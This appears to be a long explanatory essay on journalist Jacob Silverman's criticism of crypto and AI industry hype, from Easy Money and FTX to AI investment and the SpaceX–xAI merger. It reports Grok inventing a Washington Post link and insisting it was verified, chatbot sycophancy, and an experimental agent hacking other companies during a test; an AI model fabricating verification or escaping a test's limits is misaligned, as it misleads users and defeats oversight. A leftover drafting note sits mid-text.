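# Jacob Silverman's Criticism of AI Industry Hype

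## Silverman's reporting on technology and cryptocurrency before the AI boom

Jacob Silverman is an American journalist who writes about technology companies, their owners and their finances. He doubts many of the AI industry's largest claims. Before writing about AI, he spent years covering social media and then cryptocurrency, a market that lost most of its value in 2022 while he was reporting on it.

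Silverman later joined a dispute over AI that has its own terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. A booster promotes AI as hugely beneficial and wants companies to build it fast. "Doomer" is a common, often dismissive label for someone who thinks advanced AI may kill or disempower humanity.

### Books and podcasts

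Silverman criticized the technology industry before he turned to cryptocurrency. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, where he is a reporter, lists three books by him. Harper published the first, *Terms of Service: Social Media and the Price of Constant Connection*, which Goodreads' *Jacob Silverman* dates to 2015. In Publishers Weekly's *Books by Jacob Silverman and Complete Book Reviews*, the reviewer called him a "much-needed digital skeptic" and said the book was about how people's ideas change as social platforms spread into daily life.

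The second book grew out of a collaboration with Ben McKenzie, an actor known for the television dramas *The O.C.* and *Gotham*. McKenzie has an economics degree, and he grew suspicious during the pandemic when a friend urged him to buy Bitcoin. In a podcast interview, Feinberg, McKenzie and Patja's *Crypto, Corruption, and Cons, with Ben McKenzie* (2026), he said that celebrities were promoting crypto in 2021 and he felt he had to speak up, so he contacted Silverman. The two wrote articles together until they had published enough to sell a publisher on a book.

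One of those articles, "Celebrity Crypto Shilling Is a Moral Disaster", ran with a collage of Lindsay Lohan, Kim Kardashian and Tom Brady. Newsletter writer Molly White later called the picture prescient. By December 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had fined Kardashian $1.25 million, and FTX, the exchange Brady had endorsed, was bankrupt. In the summer of 2022, the pair also published a report from El Salvador, whose president had adopted bitcoin as a currency. According to The Intercept's (2022) summary of the report, bitcoin had brought waves of repression and no prosperity.

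Abrams published *Easy Money: Cryptocurrency, Casino Capitalism, and the Golden Age of Fraud* on July 18, 2023, according to its page for the book. McKenzie narrates the book in the first person and has since done most of the public explaining of its argument. Silverman shares responsibility for that argument as co-author, but many of its best-known phrasings are McKenzie's.

Silverman also hosted podcasts for CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. His first series, *The Naked Emperor*, was about Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and its first episode is dated March 13, 2023 on Audible (*The Naked Emperor Episode 1*, 2023). His second, *The Making of Musk*, looks for the roots of Elon Musk's ambitions in his youth in apartheid South Africa. Channel Canada announced four episodes, starting on October 7, 2025. NetGalley's *Gilded Rage* lists the same date for Bloomsbury's US release of his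 third book, *Gilded Rage: Elon Musk and the Radicalization of Silicon Valley*. *The shifting politics of Big Tech* (Walker, 2026) summarizes the book as an account of how libertarian billionaires, culture-war grievances and crypto ambitions came together behind Donald Trump.

### The argument of *Easy Money*

The book starts by comparing what buyers of shares and crypto tokens get. A share is part ownership of a business that may earn money, while a token is computer code recorded on a shared ledger, the blockchain. In Uproxx's *Ben McKenzie On His New Book And Speaking Honestly About Crypto*, McKenzie asked where the revenue stream, the product or the service was. He told Weigel (2023), in *How actor Ben McKenzie's 'bullsh-t meter' turned him into the bane of crypto*, that if the law made token issuers file quarterly accounts, they would have to report zero revenue every time.

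The owner of an asset that earns nothing can profit only by selling it to someone else for more than the purchase price. Investors who understand this may still buy if they expect to find someone more optimistic to sell to, which economists call the greater fool theory. McKenzie also borrows the economist Robert Shiller's idea of "naturally occurring" Ponzi schemes. In an ordinary Ponzi scheme, an organizer pays early investors with later investors' money and pretends it is profit. Shiller's version needs no organizer, because a rising price attracts buyers, and their buying pushes the price higher and attracts more people.

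Suppose a promoter creates 1,000 tokens with no business behind them and sells 100 of them to a first group of buyers at $1 each. The first group resells those 100 tokens to a second group at $5 each, and the second group resells them to a third at $10 each. The promoter has gained $100, the first group $400, and the second group $500. These gains add up to the $1,000 that the third group paid. Because the tokens produce no income, the third group can recover its money only by selling them to a fourth.

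At the latest price of $10, all 1,000 tokens have a market value of $10,000, but their current outside owners have paid only $1,000. The promoter still holds 900 tokens, worth $9,000 on paper, and can borrow real dollars against them if a lender accepts them as collateral. If the fourth group never turns up, the price falls to whatever anyone will pay, and the lender loses money too. By contrast, the owner of a $10 share that pays $1 a year would get the $10 back in ten years even without finding another buyer, provided the business kept paying.

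Because the token generates no income, promoters have to keep persuading new people to buy, and the price soon falls if they pause. McKenzie made this argument to the Senate Banking Committee in *Testimony of Mr. Ben McKenzie Schenkkan* (2022), where he called cryptocurrency "only a story" and an economic narrative, Shiller's term for a contagious story that changes how people make economic decisions. Promoters said crypto would serve people without bank accounts, free people from banks altogether, or build wealth for families that had none. McKenzie granted that these stories drew on real grievances, above all the 2008 financial crisis, and he thought that was why they worked.

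In March 2022 he asked Alex Mashinsky, who ran the crypto lender Celsius, which failed later that year, how much real money there was in crypto. Mashinsky said 10 to 15 percent, and that the rest was speculation. The whole market was then worth about $1.8 trillion, so his estimate implied $180 billion to $270 billion of real money. This was one executive's guess, and McKenzie suspected that the true sum was far lower.

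The reviewer for Fortune (2023) pointed out that the book insists crypto has no use while describing people who use it to get money out of authoritarian states and war zones. The objection is fair, and McKenzie has since partly conceded the point. In the 2026 podcast, he mentioned a woman in Afghanistan who runs a company and makes payments in Bitcoin because the Taliban do not let her use a bank. Such demand can support part of crypto's price, but how much is a separate question. McKenzie thinks ordinary buyers mostly gamble, while criminals use crypto to get paid.

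Gold is a harder case because, like a token, it pays its owner nothing, yet people have prized it for thousands of years. McKenzie answers that all money rests on social agreement, and that the dollar has a powerful state behind it while a token has only its promoters. That may well be right, but it implies that belief can support a price for a very long time. The book's argument identifies what a token's price rests on, but not when the price will fall. McKenzie bet on a crypto crash too early and, by Uproxx's account, lost about the cost of a house. He told the site that he had been right about crypto but wrong about the timing, "which is still wrong for investing".

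### The interview with Sam Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried was the most respectable figure in the crypto business when McKenzie and Silverman interviewed him in July 2022. His exchange, FTX, took customers' deposits and let them trade crypto. He had also founded Alameda Research, a trading firm that was supposed to be separate. Gibson (2023), in *The biggest Ponzi of all time*, relays the book's account that he gave mostly roundabout answers to the hardest questions and played with a fidget spinner. McKenzie asked him, as he had asked Mashinsky, how much real money was left in crypto, and Bankman-Fried thought it was about $200 billion.

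It was a striking admission from the head of an exchange then valued at $32 billion, but it concerned the whole market and revealed nothing about the state of FTX. The two reporters left with their suspicions of crypto confirmed, but they had not uncovered the fraud. Other journalists had similar access that month and drew the opposite conclusion. Fortune's finance and crypto editor talked with Bankman-Fried for more than an hour in a New York hotel. The rest of the headline on his November article, *How SBF fooled everyone* (Roberts, 2022), included him among those fooled.

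FTX collapsed that month. John Ray, a specialist in failed companies who had worked on Enron, took over as chief executive early on November 11, according to Ray (2022), *Testimony of John Ray III, CEO, FTX Debtors*. He told Congress that what happened at FTX was "old-fashioned embezzlement" and that a company handling billions of dollars had kept its books in QuickBooks, an off-the-shelf accounting program, as the public radio station BTPM (2022) reported.

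Prosecutors later showed that Bankman-Fried told customers FTX held their deposits safely and apart from its own assets, while he had colleagues alter the exchange's code so that Alameda could withdraw almost without limit. He spent the money on investments, real estate, political donations and Alameda's debts, and gave lenders and investors false financial statements to keep them calm. According to the announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, he took more than $8 billion from customers, more than $1.7 billion from investors in FTX and more than $1.3 billion from lenders to Alameda. A jury convicted him on seven counts in November 2023, and the judge sentenced him on March 28, 2024.

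Senator Pat Toomey, the senior Republican at the hearing where McKenzie testified, did not think this vindicated *Easy Money*. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Toomey: Misconduct, Not Crypto, to Blame for FTX Collapse* (2022), he asked his colleagues to separate one man's wrongdoing from the assets his company traded. He had a point about FTX alone, because a thief can empty customer accounts at a firm that trades anything, and Ray's description of the crime has little to do with blockchains. But the Schenkkan testimony also named more than twenty other crypto businesses that had stopped or paused withdrawals in 2022. McKenzie argued that much of the customers' money had never been there, because speculation had pushed crypto prices far above the dollars behind them. One founder's dishonesty cannot explain why so many businesses halted withdrawals, but a general fall in prices after a credit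 boom might, with or without fraud.

### What Silverman looked for

Silverman gave his own account of the collapse in *The Many Confessions of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022), an article for The Nation dated December 2. Two days earlier, hmm

(Drafting slip: please delete the unfinished sentence above that begins "Two days earlier". The paragraph continues here.)

The article was about an interview that Andrew Ross Sorkin of the New York Times had just conducted with Bankman-Fried at a conference. Sorkin kept asking whether FTX and Alameda had "commingled" their funds, which let Bankman-Fried reply that he had not done so knowingly. Silverman thought the word was too kind. He wanted to know whether Bankman-Fried had diverted customers' deposits, a sum he put at up to $10 billion, somewhat above the figure prosecutors later gave. He also noted that FTX customers had often wired their money to a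 bank account belonging to Alameda, which was hard to explain away.

Silverman saw FTX as a story about money, "real and fake", and where it went. He expected some of the truth to come out in the bankruptcy process, but none to come from putting Bankman-Fried on a conference stage.

Three questions run through this work. The list is a summary of his reporting and not a method he has set out himself.

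- **Who profits if people believe the claim?** Silverman followed FTX's donations to both parties and its effort to steer crypto regulation away from the SEC and toward an agency he considered more pliant.
- **What does the product do today?** In El Salvador the government's own figures showed that its crypto wallet, Chivo, carried less than 2 percent of the money that citizens abroad sent home.
- **Can an outsider check the accounts?** Silverman asked how Alameda had paid for the more than $36 billion in tokens it reportedly bought from Tether, a company that issues crypto meant to hold a steady dollar price.

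The second question works well for judging a product already on sale, but it is a poor guide to a technology that is improving quickly because it covers only the present. It also distinguishes a token with no revenue from a company with paying customers, which matters when comparing crypto and AI investment.

Silverman kept asking such questions after the crash. The Nation's *Jacob Silverman* lists a July 2025 article on whether a United Arab Emirates company that had put $100 million into World Liberty Financial, a Trump-aligned crypto venture, really existed. Two months later he published "Elon Musk's AI Grift", and in February 2026 he described Musk's latest merger as little more than vaporware, a product that a company promotes but has not built and may never deliver.

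## What Silverman said in 2025 about AI's abilities and dangers, and what 2026 showed

In spring 2025, Silverman published an essay in the Financial Times about what he called the "hostile internet". He adapted the term from hostile architecture, in which designers try to stop people from lingering in public spaces. His example was New York's Moynihan Train Hall, which cost $1.6 billion and has shops, cameras and giant advertising screens but almost nowhere to sit. He thought today's consumer internet companies had made similar choices. They want clicks, data and purchases, and anyone who goes online for another reason has to work around them.

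Silverman treats AI here mainly as a cheap source of slop, low-quality material that people mass-produce with generative AI. Platforms reward views, so people have an incentive to flood them with it. Silverman took much of this from the journalist Max Read, who had called slop the most widespread use yet found for generative AI apps. Silverman also wrote that generative AI is not designed to produce facts but "an answer that fits into the pattern of reality", and that it can become a "lying machine" when people ask it to assess the world.

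### Plausible answers and the Grok test

A language model learns from a huge amount of text which words are likely to come next. If a user asks for a source, the model can produce a citation with the features of a real one, such as a well-known newspaper, a suitable date and a web address in the usual format, for an article that doesn't exist. These inventions are called hallucinations, and Silverman noted that several lawyers had got into trouble for citing invented cases in court filings.

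He ran into the problem himself while writing about the American ban on TikTok, an earlier version of which also covered the Chinese messaging app WeChat. He asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, how many people in the United States used WeChat in August 2020. Grok gave two estimates from analytics firms and attributed both to Washington Post reporting. Silverman asked for a link to the lower estimate, from a firm then called App Annie, but the link did not work.

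When he pointed this out, Grok replied that the address appeared to be valid. He asked whether the article was real. Grok listed many supposed verification steps, though it said it could not open web pages to test the link, and concluded that the article was real and the fault was probably on Silverman's end. He began to doubt himself and searched again, but found nothing. Grok did not concede that it might have "conflated details or misattributed the source" until he stated flatly that the article did not exist, and even then it first wrote several hundred more words. He compared the exchange to arguing with "an especially lucid drunk".

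Grok's stated reason for its confidence was that the link matched the Post's standard address format. A fabricated link can match that format as easily as a real one, so the verification steps made the answer longer and made it seem careful, but added no evidence. This illustrates what Silverman meant by an answer that fits a pattern.

It is also one conversation with one chatbot, so it cannot show how often Grok invented sources in 2025, whether its competitors did any better, or whether the fault is permanent. A developer can connect a chatbot to a search tool that opens a page before citing it, and can train the model further on questions with checkable answers. Either step can make the output more accurate, even though the model still generates likely text.

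Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, described a worse case the following January in *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations* (Savage, 2026). He examined how Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI generates with Grok, described his career. According to its entry, the Washington Examiner had demanded that he retract coverage of John Durham, the special counsel who investigated the origins of the FBI's Trump–Russia inquiry. In fact Savage had demanded corrections from the Examiner. A lawyer hired by the Times had sent the Examiner two letters, and it had corrected one of the two statements Savage objected to and added a note of regret. Grok had reversed the episode and, Savage wrote, "invented articles that do not exist" to support its version.

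Silverman was at least asking a question and could argue with the answer, whereas a reader of an encyclopedia entry sees a finished text about a real person and has less reason to suspect it. Corrections were possible but took some work. A follow-up, *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026), described how someone named Belmont got Grok to delete one falsehood by directing it to that single claim. The claim relied on an article that predated the plea agreement it was supposed to discuss. Grok accepted a Justice Department press release and Savage's own blog post as evidence against the claim. The result was right, but it depended on the injured party having a blog and on somebody taking the trouble to submit the correction.

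Silverman's complaint about unreliable products therefore held up into 2026, at least for Grok. Neither case gives an error rate, and both came before the much stronger models of late 2026, so they are poor evidence about AI products in general. His practical advice to check that the source exists, which he implies more than he states, has held up better than his description of the technology.

### "Vibe physics" and the mathematics problems

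Silverman has also doubted what powerful people say they can do with AI. In *Gilded Rage: Talking With Jacob Silverman*, the economist Paul Krugman (2025) wondered whether the very rich could shut out all expertise except their own and their friends'. Silverman, who had once ghostwritten for wealthy people, said that they often want a reputation for something other than what they are known for, and gave the example of Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive of Uber.

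Kalanick had appeared on the *All-In* podcast that summer and talked about using ChatGPT or Grok to explore the edges of what physicists know about the quantum world. He called it "vibe physics". Silverman did not believe Kalanick was anywhere near the limits of known physics, but said he could claim to be and the others on the show would "just nod along".

Earlier in the conversation, Silverman had brought up "sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and encourage whatever idea they propose. He compared it to the way social media companies tune their platforms for engagement. He did not connect sycophancy to Kalanick, but the connection is easy to make. An amateur proposes an idea, the chatbot praises it and produces more text that sounds like physics, his friends are impressed, and none of them can find the mistake.

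Krugman then said that people had recently claimed an AI model had solved open problems in mathematics, but the model had actually found solutions that mathematicians had already published in obscure papers. Silverman replied that he had not heard of this and called it remarkable. Krugman told a similar story about ChatGPT, which produced something like Donald Trump's announced tariffs when people asked it for a set that would eliminate the American trade deficit. Krugman said the model had absorbed a book by Trump's adviser Peter Navarro and was repeating it.

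Both stories are Krugman's, so critics should not hold Silverman to them. But they fit a line in Silverman's Financial Times essay, where he described generative AI as having ingested much of human knowledge while "regurgitating slop and simulacra of truth". Even in 2025, that was a little unfair to the mathematics case, because finding a forgotten paper that answers a question is useful to a researcher, although it is a much smaller feat than answering the question.

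A year later, AI models were solving problems with no published solution. Silverman had distinguished plausible answers from facts, and the two are easier to tell apart in mathematics than in reporting. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests each logical step and rejects an argument that merely looks right.

If a model generates a hundred plausible proofs and ninety-nine are wrong, they do little harm, because Lean will reject them. No such check exists for Silverman's question about WeChat. The number of users is itself an estimate, and a reporter has to find out who made it and how. AI is likely to be more dependable where its answers can be checked easily and strictly, so excellent results in mathematics do not guarantee that a newspaper citation is genuine.

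Silverman's criticism of exaggerated claims about AI's abilities has held up only in part. Kalanick's claims about physics look no better than they did in 2025, because a flattering conversation with a chatbot is not a discovery. But "regurgitating" has become a bad description of what the strongest models do. Silverman did not predict that AI would fail at mathematics, so the events of 2026 did not refute a forecast of his, but his joke about Kalanick, though fair, quickly became misleading as a description of the technology.

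### "Not an apocalyptic risk, no"

Silverman's best-known statement about the danger of AI comes from an interview he gave before *Gilded Rage* came out, for *My Internet*, a regular questionnaire in the newsletter Embedded. Nick, the interviewer, asked whether AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work), which "many AI boosters have warned of", actually pose a risk to humanity. Silverman's full answer was "Not an apocalyptic risk, no."

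In that answer, Silverman denied that such systems threaten to end or ruin human life as a whole. His denial is compatible with nearly any lesser harm, including fraud, surveillance, autonomous weapons and accidents that kill many people. It also does not make clear whether he thinks anyone can build AGI. He may think that superintelligence will never exist, or that it could exist and remain under control, and evidence against one of these beliefs might not count against the other. He also gave no probability, so it is unclear whether he would call a 1 percent chance of extinction "no risk" or just a low one.

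He gave no argument either, which is normal for a light questionnaire that also asked about his taste in podcasts. He evidently does take some catastrophes seriously, since in the same interview he spent far longer on relations with China and said that a shooting war would be "a world-historic calamity".

His longer interviews that autumn add little on this point. On the WhoWhatWhy podcast, the host mentioned the pursuit of AGI in his introduction, but Silverman talked about San Francisco's "AI bubble", weapons and surveillance systems for the government, and the authoritarian streak that huge AI projects bring out in their owners. Krugman did not ask him about extinction. A year later, Goodman (2026) quoted him in *A Radicalized Silicon Valley Is Shaping Trump's AI Policies* on the anger of tech billionaires who lack "free rein" over areas including AI. In all of these, the danger Silverman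 describes comes from the people who own the technology.

Silverman came closest to giving a reason in the Financial Times, where he quoted Read's remark that, judging by the slop online, AI looks less like an "apocalyptic machine-god" and more like the perfect tool for internet marketers. This was a reasonable description of how people were using AI at the time, but it is a weak argument about superintelligence because it is based only on those uses.

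People who fear extinction from AI usually have in mind a scenario in which an AI system becomes capable enough to overpower human institutions, it pursues something its developers did not intend, and they fail to notice or stop it in time. Anyone who thinks the risk is negligible needs a reason to dispute at least one of these steps. Silverman has not indicated which one he would dispute, and events in 2026 made some of them harder to dispute.

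In July, OpenAI disclosed that an experimental AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had secretly hacked into several other companies. According to Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* (2026), the hacking happened during what was supposed to be a controlled test. By then, more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies were asking the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. The physicist Max Tegmark called the rogue agent a "canary in the coal mine".

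An intrusion of this kind is far from an apocalypse, but the test failed to contain the agent, which weakens the case for trusting developers to keep their systems under control. The risk also goes well beyond Silverman's 2025 examples, such as false links that waste a reporter's time, because an agent that breaks into a real company can do damage before anyone reads its output.

David Krueger, a safety researcher at the University of Montreal, drew a much darker conclusion. In Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026), he said people should expect such break-ins because developers understand so little about their models, and he called for regulation and moratoriums to reduce the risk of extinction. "We just don't know how to build it safely," he said. That may be true, but it doesn't by itself show that unsafe AI would kill everyone. Krueger's argument also depends on the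 claim that capabilities will keep growing until people cannot recover from a failure.

Some people inside the companies accept that claim. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in September that the industry understands the potential risks and is moving ahead anyway. He said that almost everyone at the two companies saw a decent chance that their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Brian Merchant, a technology critic, reported in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) that several current employees had publicly confirmed that they were worried too. A handful of employees cannot establish what almost everyone believes, and a widespread fear can be mistaken. Still, the question put to Silverman attributed such warnings to boosters,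 and that label does not fit Coxon, who quit and accused the industry of recklessness. Merchant himself wrote that AI will not exterminate the human race. He thinks that what the big technology companies are already doing is bad enough.

Embedded asked Silverman about AGI and superintelligence, so the lack of a catastrophe from weaker systems cannot prove his answer right. It could still be right, since nobody has shown that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. But he has not yet given an argument for it, and he would now also have to explain why the break-ins of 2026 don't count against it.

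## Is the AI boom like the crypto bubble? Silverman on AI investment, 2025 to 2026

Silverman has written much more about the money behind AI than about superintelligence. By November 2025 he was writing of an "AI bubble". Although he co-wrote a book on crypto fraud, he has not argued at length that AI is a repeat of the crypto bubble. His articles and interviews from this period compare AI with crypto only in passing, mostly to make a point about the investors.

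### "The only bet"

Silverman made one of these remarks in October 2025, when Krugman suggested to him that many tech billionaires felt their glory days were behind them. Silverman cited Marc Andreessen, who helped create the web browser, became a very successful investor and then bet heavily on crypto, "which didn't do so well". He said Silicon Valley might be out of big ideas, and that he had heard even the investor Peter Thiel talk about AI as the only thing left. Silverman thought AI was the only bet these men felt they could make, which might show their "poverty of imagination". When Krugman brought up solar power, batteries and the Covid vaccine, Silverman agreed that capital could be better allocated.

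Investors with one big idea left have a reason to overpay for it, because they are all competing for shares in the same few companies. But a shortage of other ideas does not affect what AI will earn, so their investments could still be profitable. The word "only" is also too strong by Silverman's own account, since he later described Silicon Valley's new enthusiasm for building weapons and winning government contracts, which Andreessen's firm promotes as "American dynamism".

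Silverman had drawn a closer parallel a month earlier, in *Elon Musk's AI Grift* (2025). He argued that the same investors kept funding Musk's companies, including the Boring Company, a tunnel venture he called a near-complete bust, because they wanted access to a powerful man, much like the people who put millions into World Liberty Financial. His evidence about who they were included a list of X's shareholders, which a judge had unsealed at his request. It named investors tied to several authoritarian Middle Eastern states, but did not give amounts or show why anyone had invested.

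If Silverman is right about the motive, the price of a stake in a Musk company partly reflects Musk's influence, and a buyer might accept a poor return as a business accepts the cost of a lobbyist. That would be a good reason to distrust the valuations from xAI's private fundraising. Musk valued xAI and X together at $113 billion in March 2025, and by July there were reports of a new round at up to $200 billion. The argument is weaker for publicly traded shares, because buying a few of them doesn't give an investor access to Musk.

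### Circular deals

Silverman made his most direct case that AI is a bubble in *The Grim Spectacle of Trump's Gaudy Saudi Summit* (2025), without relying on the comparison to crypto. He described "circular, highly leveraged financial relationships" among AI companies and judged their revenues "far from enough" to pay for the data centers they were building. He expected the bubble to keep growing as long as Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states were willing to subsidize it.

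Suppose a chipmaker makes a circular deal, investing $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and the AI company looks well funded, but no outside customer has paid either of them. If customers come later, the chipmaker has merely helped a buyer get started, but if they don't, it loses both its investment and its future sales to that buyer. Debt makes this worse because loans must be repaid on schedule even if customers come late.

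A deal between OpenAI and Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, raised this worry. Goldman (2025) writes in *Meet the power broker of the AI age* that OpenAI would pay Nvidia cash for chips while Nvidia took a stake in OpenAI, and that Nvidia had also reportedly discussed guaranteeing OpenAI's loans. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, called such transactions the unhealthy part of the AI business and said they could artificially prop up valuations.

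### The SpaceX–xAI merger

Silverman's most detailed example is Musk's decision in February 2026 to merge his rocket company, SpaceX, with xAI. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion, up from $800 billion in December, and xAI at $250 billion. Musk promised data centers in space. SpaceX planned to run AI on up to 1 million solar-powered satellites, and Musk thought launches could begin within two or three years.

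In the headline of Silverman's *Why Elon Musk's Latest Mega Merger Is Little More than Vaporware* (2026), "vaporware" describes the whole merger, but the article's objections are more specific. Silverman objected that the hardware did not exist, that SpaceX would have to replace or augment it every five years, and that launch costs would have to fall far below anything SpaceX or its rivals had achieved. "None of this is really financially feasible," he wrote, though he gave no calculation.

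He also objected to SpaceX paying xAI's owners with $250 billion in new shares, which diluted SpaceX's existing shareholders by reducing the percentage of the company each owned. Dilution does not always cost shareholders money. On the deal's figures, SpaceX's owners went from holding all of a $1 trillion company to holding 80 percent of a $1.25 trillion company, a stake still worth $1 trillion. But if xAI was really worth $50 billion, the merged company would be worth $1.05 trillion and their share $840 billion, so they would have given $160 billion to xAI's owners.

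The objection therefore depends on xAI's true value, and Musk was on both sides of the negotiation. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Four theories about the SpaceX - xAI merger* that the price was far too high, at about a thousand times xAI's revenue compared with sixty times for SpaceX. Silverman noticed that there was so little protest because some investors owned both companies. Anyone with 1 percent of each ended up with 1 percent of the merged company, whatever price Musk chose.

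SpaceX filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), in May, and outsiders could finally see its accounts. Jacobin's *SpaceX's IPO* (2026) reported that the AI segment had lost two dollars in 2025 for every dollar of revenue. Investors still bought the shares, and Fortune put the offering at $75 billion. Silverman had expected SpaceX to raise at least $50 billion that summer. Trading began on June 12 and made Musk a trillionaire, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Means We're All Along for the Elon Musk Ride Now* (2026). Fortune reported that the stock had lost half its value by August 4, but that day SpaceX reported revenue of $7.8 billion, nearly $1 billion more than Wall Street expected.

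The shares closed at $138.74 on December 3. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 13.58 billion shares, so the company was worth about $1.88 trillion, roughly 50% more than in February. Some of the increase is cash from new shareholders. The valuation was about 60 times annualized revenue (the $7.8 billion quarter multiplied by four), so SpaceX would have to grow enormously to justify it.

The space data centers are still a plan. Federal regulators approved the satellites in November, and SpaceX intends to launch the first data center in late 2027, according to The News International's *SpaceX shares could nearly double as orbital data center plans gain momentum* (2026). That would meet Musk's timetable, but regulatory approval does not reduce launch costs. The research firm Bernstein nevertheless forecasts about 3,100 Starship flights for AI infrastructure by 2031 and $792 billion in annual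 revenue, roughly 25 times the whole company's annualized revenue in that quarter.

"Vaporware" is therefore still a fair word for the space data centers, though SpaceX could yet build them. It fits the merged company poorly, since that company has rockets, a satellite internet service and a huge data center in Memphis. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic's SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows* that Anthropic agreed in May to buy computing power from the Memphis data center, which reportedly holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Unlike the cases in which one Musk company paid another, this deal was with an outside competitor, one that Musk had publicly insulted.

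Silverman ended his article by predicting that Musk's machine would fall apart one day but that the merger would probably delay the collapse. He has been right so far, but the prediction was safe because either a rising share price or a crash would fit it. In its filing, SpaceX also says it is evaluating a combination with Tesla, Musk's car company. Fortune (2026) calculated in July that SpaceX's investors would own only 55 percent of the combined company, so Silverman's complaint about dilution may soon matter to many more shareholders.

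### Where the comparison with crypto holds

AI and crypto have attracted some of the same investors, including Andreessen. Silverman has also reported on Gulf money in both Musk's companies and World Liberty Financial. This overlap is weak evidence about AI, since people who back many risky ventures will back some bad ones. Andreessen, for example, invested in crypto but also helped create an early web browser.

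Prices in both markets also depend on forecasts. A crypto buyer has to predict what the next buyer will pay, while an AI investor has to predict how much customers will spend and what it will cost to serve them. Promises about AGI can make the AI investor's forecast almost as hard to test as the crypto buyer's. Silverman wrote that AI is unreliable from day to day while "its godlike ascension to AGI is assumed", and that AI companies expect AGI to justify their spending after the fact. If investors accept this, a disappointing year might not lower prices, because investors still expect the payoff later.

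Outsiders can check far more about AI companies than they could about FTX, but their access has limits. SpaceX has billions in revenue and now files quarterly accounts, which token issuers did not have to do. Nvidia has filed such accounts for decades, but on December 4, 2026, it announced that its latest quarterly report would be late. It said senior managers had failed to disclose relationships as company policy required and had not set the right "tone at the top", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia delays 10-Q, admits management failings as scrutiny over Huang mounts* (2026).

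The company also said that its auditor's favorable opinion of its internal controls no longer held, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*. Internal controls are the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud before accounts are published. Nvidia had found no resulting errors in the accounts it had already published, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026). This is far less serious than the fraud at FTX, but it is still a serious problem at the company whose sales figures people cite most often as proof that the AI boom is real.

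### Customers, revenue and railroads

The comparison with crypto is weakest on customers, because AI companies sell products that people use and pay for. In November 2025, Goldman reported that OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to computing capacity while reportedly making about $13 billion a year. OpenAI would pay the $1.4 trillion over many years, but even over ten years it would come to $140 billion a year, more than ten times the company's revenue. Silverman was correct when he wrote "far from enough" that month.

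By May 2026 some customers wanted more AI than they could get. Anthropic said the computing power from Memphis would expand capacity for its paying subscribers, who had been complaining about usage limits. Goldman also reported a survey of 10,000 businesses by the data company Dun & Bradstreet, in which 60 percent said AI had brought them a measurable return. A measurable return can be small, so the survey does not show how much more these businesses would pay.

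This demand counts against one popular version of the bubble argument. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* argued that language models could not improve enough in the near term to bring in the revenue the industry needed, and questioned whether users who had paid $4 billion in 2024 would soon pay hundreds of billions. The models did improve, which undercuts the essay's main premise, but better models do not guarantee revenue on that scale. Silverman's argument holds up better because he said that customers were not paying enough to cover the spending, which may still be true, rather than that they would refuse to pay.

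Demand for its chips had made Nvidia the world's most valuable company by November 2025, but its revenue is other companies' spending, so it doesn't show whether those companies will earn their money back. American Affairs cites estimates that the largest data center companies would need more than $2 trillion in revenue by 2030 to justify their plans. That is more than 150 times the $13 billion a year that OpenAI was reportedly making in November 2025. Data centers have customers besides OpenAI, but AI sales would still have to grow very fast for years.

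Platformer's *We may now know what kind of AI bubble this is* advised readers in its subtitle to "think railroads, not crypto." Many nineteenth-century investors lost the money they put into railroads, although the trains were real and people wanted to ride them. A hypothetical company borrows $100 million at 6 percent annual interest to build a line. Passengers pay $20 million a year and the trains cost $17 million to run, so the company has only $3 million to cover $6 million in interest. It goes bankrupt, and a new owner buys the line for $40 million. The new owner keeps the trains running and earns a 7.5 percent return from the same $3 million, but the lenders have lost $60 million.

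An AI company with excellent products and millions of customers could fail in the same way if it paid too much to build its data centers. High revenue therefore distinguishes AI from a crypto token as an investment, but it doesn't rule out a bubble. It would also be a mistake to assume that a technology is bad because its shares are overpriced. The railroad analogy may even be too favorable to AI investors, because tracks can last for decades while chips become outdated within several years. After a crash, a new owner would get the buildings and power lines but would soon need new chips.

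In 2025, optimists in the industry were already justifying further investment by distinguishing useful industrial bubbles from purely speculative ones. Thornhill (2025), in *AI's double bubble trouble*, thought it likely that both kinds were under way at once. The evidence of late 2026 fits this view fairly well. Data centers full of Nvidia's chips already serve paying customers, while SpaceX's price depends heavily on data centers that nobody has launched. Even so, in October the former technology investor Roger McNamee (2026), in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, still saw an AI bubble that threatened global financial stability.

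### What a financial interest shows

Silverman's habit of asking who profits from a claim is useful here, but it is easy to take too far. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the company's spending by telling Goldman that with ten times more computing power, the company might not have ten times more revenue, "but I don't think we would be that far." He was raising money for data centers at the time, so he had a strong incentive to say this.

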